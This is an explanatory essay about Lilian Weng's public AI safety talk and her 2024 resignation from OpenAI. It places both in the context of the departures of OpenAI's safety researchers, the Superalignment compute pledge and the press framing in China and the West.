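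Even RLHF isn't exclusive to OpenAI. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, worked out the approach together in 2017, and many companies now use it. One of the researchers, Jan Leike, was then at DeepMind. He later joined OpenAI and in 2024 publicly accused it of neglecting safety.

Saying that Weng "avoided" OpenAI suggests that she decided not to discuss it, but a listener can only observe that it did not come up. A popular talk about dogs and data has no obvious place for the speaker's employer, and we cannot infer what Weng thought of OpenAI from its absence.

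### What her job could have illustrated

Weng asked the public to share responsibility for AI safety, but she left out her own work, which would have shown the audience what that responsibility involves inside a company. By November 2024 her Safety Systems team had more than 80 people, including researchers, engineers and policy specialists.

The preparedness team, which Rafieyan reports Weng took over that summer, had an even more concrete procedure to describe. Under OpenAI's policy at the time, the team rated a model's risk in each category as low, medium, high or critical. The company could release the model only if every rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place. A general audience can follow this rule without mathematics and ask sensible questions about it, such as who checks the ratings.

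OpenAI also named Weng to the board's new safety and security committee in May 2024, when its members included both directors and senior staff. In September the company limited membership to directors from outside management, so she no longer had a seat by the time of the talk.

### The dispute over safety in 2024

The talk came at the end of a year in which many of OpenAI's safety researchers had left. The argument centred on the Superalignment team, which was separate from Weng's. OpenAI had set it up in July 2023 to find out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company pledged 20% of its existing computing resources to the problem and aimed to solve it within four years, according to Fortune (2024).

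The word "existing" matters in that pledge because safety research's share of computing power can shrink as the company grows. If a company with 100 units of computing power sets aside 20 for safety research and later expands to 400, those 20 units make up only 5% of the total. The company has kept its promise, but its priorities have shifted considerably. Safety research also competes for machines with products, which bring in money. Fortune noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was prepared to burn billions of dollars a year pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) but still had to find investors to pay for it.

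The team's two leaders, Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. He added that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

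Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. In a longer statement, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the company's record and argued that nobody had a proven playbook for reaching AGI safely. Their answer was conciliatory but did not resolve Leike's main complaint, which was about how OpenAI divided its resources. They gave no figures for how much computing power his team had received.

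The departures continued, and in August Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left. Fortune (2024) defines AGI safety as work to ensure that a future AGI does not pose catastrophic or even existential danger. Kokotajlo's estimate counts people who left for different reasons. Co-founder John Schulman, who was on his list, moved to the rival company Anthropic and wrote that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving.

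Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned in October after more than six years. OpenAI also disbanded the AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Brundage thought that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready, and he did not expect OpenAI's leaders to dispute this. He said he left because he wanted more independence and freedom to publish. OpenAI said it supported his decision to continue his policy research outside the industry.

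These departures did not directly weaken the safeguards on ChatGPT, which were the Safety Systems team's job. OpenAI's investment in that large and growing team was real, but it did not address Leike's criticism. A company can get much better at stopping its current chatbot from giving dangerous advice while neglecting the problem he cared about most, which was controlling far more capable systems. Weng's work on preparedness fell somewhere between these two efforts, since it tested new models for abilities that could become catastrophic.

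### A Chinese success story

The first reports of the talk did not discuss this dispute. tech360.tv's summary, which draws on the South China Morning Post, mentions Weng's degree from Peking University, her recent promotion, and the praise that Chinese researchers at OpenAI had received from mainland media and institutions. The summary presents the talk as news partly because a Chinese scientist had risen so high in a leading American company.

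MacroPolo's figures on the growing share of researchers from China support the point that Chinese talent had become more important to American AI. MacroPolo assigns researchers to the country where they took their first degree, so Weng would count as a researcher from China. The figures cover American institutions as a whole, so OpenAI's share could be higher or lower.

The website tech360.tv observes that many contributors to OpenAI's latest model appeared to have Chinese surnames. Surnames are a poor guide to where someone comes from, since a researcher called Chen may have grown up in Shanghai, Singapore or San Francisco.

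Chinese coverage of OpenAI's staff included more careful counts, but these have a similar problem. One count found that 9 of the 87 people in the core team behind ChatGPT, or about 10%, were ethnically Chinese. Only five of the nine earned their first degrees in mainland China, so MacroPolo's method could give a share as low as 6%. The same coverage counted 4 ethnically Chinese people among the 13 developers of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and 5 among the 9 leaders of the GPT-4o mini project. The GPT-4o mini share, 56%, covers only project leaders, while the ChatGPT share covers a whole team, so the two figures don't show a steep rise.

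### The resignation

Weng announced her resignation on X on 8 November 2024 (9 November in China), with 15 November as her last day. She called it a very difficult decision and said that after almost seven years at OpenAI she was ready for a reset and something new. She also said she was proud of the Safety Systems team and confident that it would continue to do well.

OpenAI thanked Weng for her contributions to safety research and technical safeguards, and said it was confident the team would keep playing a key role in making its systems safe and reliable.

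Weng made no complaint about safety in her departure announcement. People often leave a company politely whatever they think of it, so this is only weak evidence that she had none.

Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, published a week later, nevertheless included Weng in a long list of safety-minded employees who had left. The article reported the resignation of Richard Ngo, who had worked under Brundage, and named him as the latest on the list, followed by Weng, Brundage, Sutskever and Leike. Unlike Weng, Ngo expressed doubts, telling colleagues that the past year had left him with many unanswered questions and that he found it harder to believe his work at OpenAI would do good in the long run.

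Such a list is good evidence that OpenAI was losing experienced people, which matters whatever their reasons, because a new head of safety needs time to learn what the old one knew. It is much weaker evidence of a shared protest, because some of those listed had made accusations against the company while others had said only that they wanted a change.

Johannes Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst, succeeded Weng as head of safety systems. The Next Web reported in 2026 that he was leaving too, after a reorganisation that merged the safety and research teams under Mia Glaese. OpenAI had now put a research leader in charge of its safety organisation for the second time in less than two years. The report describes Glaese's position, vice-president of research and safety, as new, although Weng had held the same title in 2024.

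People who want safety staff to influence how a model is trained may welcome such a merger, because the two groups can work together from the start. The risk is that the manager who decides whether a safety concern should delay a model is also responsible for finishing it. Leike's complaint about priorities would apply to either arrangement if the safety staff lacked the resources to do their work.

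### The same talk under a new headline

Weng gave the talk before she announced her resignation, and tech360.tv had covered it by 6 November without mentioning a resignation. DataFunTalk later published the transcript in an article that opens with her resignation, then covers the talk, and then the departures of Brundage, Sutskever and Leike. The article's English headline, in which Weng "departs and shares" the transcript, could give the impression that she released it as a parting message.

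The new setting changes how the talk reads. On 6 November, Weng's point that safety is not just for researchers was a friendly invitation to people outside the field. The same point can sound like a warning that OpenAI could not do the job by itself when it comes before a list of safety leaders who had left the company. In a science talk, the Monkey King's headband illustrates how people might restrain a powerful system, but a reader who has just learned that the head of safety is leaving may wonder who will be left to do that.

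DataFunTalk's summary also makes the departures look more alike than they were. It says that Brundage, Sutskever and Leike all cited concerns that a focus on products had overtaken safety culture. Leike did make that charge, but Sutskever wrote in his farewell that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial, and Brundage's main public reasons for leaving were independence and freedom to publish. Whoever condensed the Chinese article into English may have introduced the error. A reader of the summary would naturally assume that Weng had left over the same concern, although her announcement did not mention it.

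English-language journalists had been grouping OpenAI's troubles in much the same way. Two weeks before the resignation, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported Brundage's exit together with a former researcher's allegation that OpenAI had broken copyright law in training its models. The stories involved different people and complaints, but both raised doubts about the company.

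Chinese coverage of the resignation also discussed the rivalry between China and the United States. Donald Trump had won the US presidential election on 5 November, and commentators speculated that his attitude to scientists with Chinese backgrounds might lead more of them to leave. Within a few days, the two subjects Weng had reportedly avoided on Bilibili had become the main context in which many people would come across her talk.

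### What viewers made of it

The number of people who watched the talk and their opinions of it are unknown. The published reports contain no viewing figures, quotes from viewers or criticism of Weng's arguments. Bilibili has hundreds of millions of users, but the talk's audience cannot be estimated from that figure because a video can reach almost any fraction of them. BestHub's English page has no reader comments, but it is a summary on a small website, so the lack of comments does not show what viewers of the talk thought.

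The comments that scroll across Bilibili's videos would be better evidence of how the talk was received than any headline. Viewers attach each comment to a particular moment, so the comments could show whether people laughed at the dog, argued about the medical data or lost interest during the explanation of RLHF. Comparing comments from before 9 November with later ones would also show whether the resignation changed how viewers interpreted the talk. The press coverage can only show that journalists changed how they framed it.
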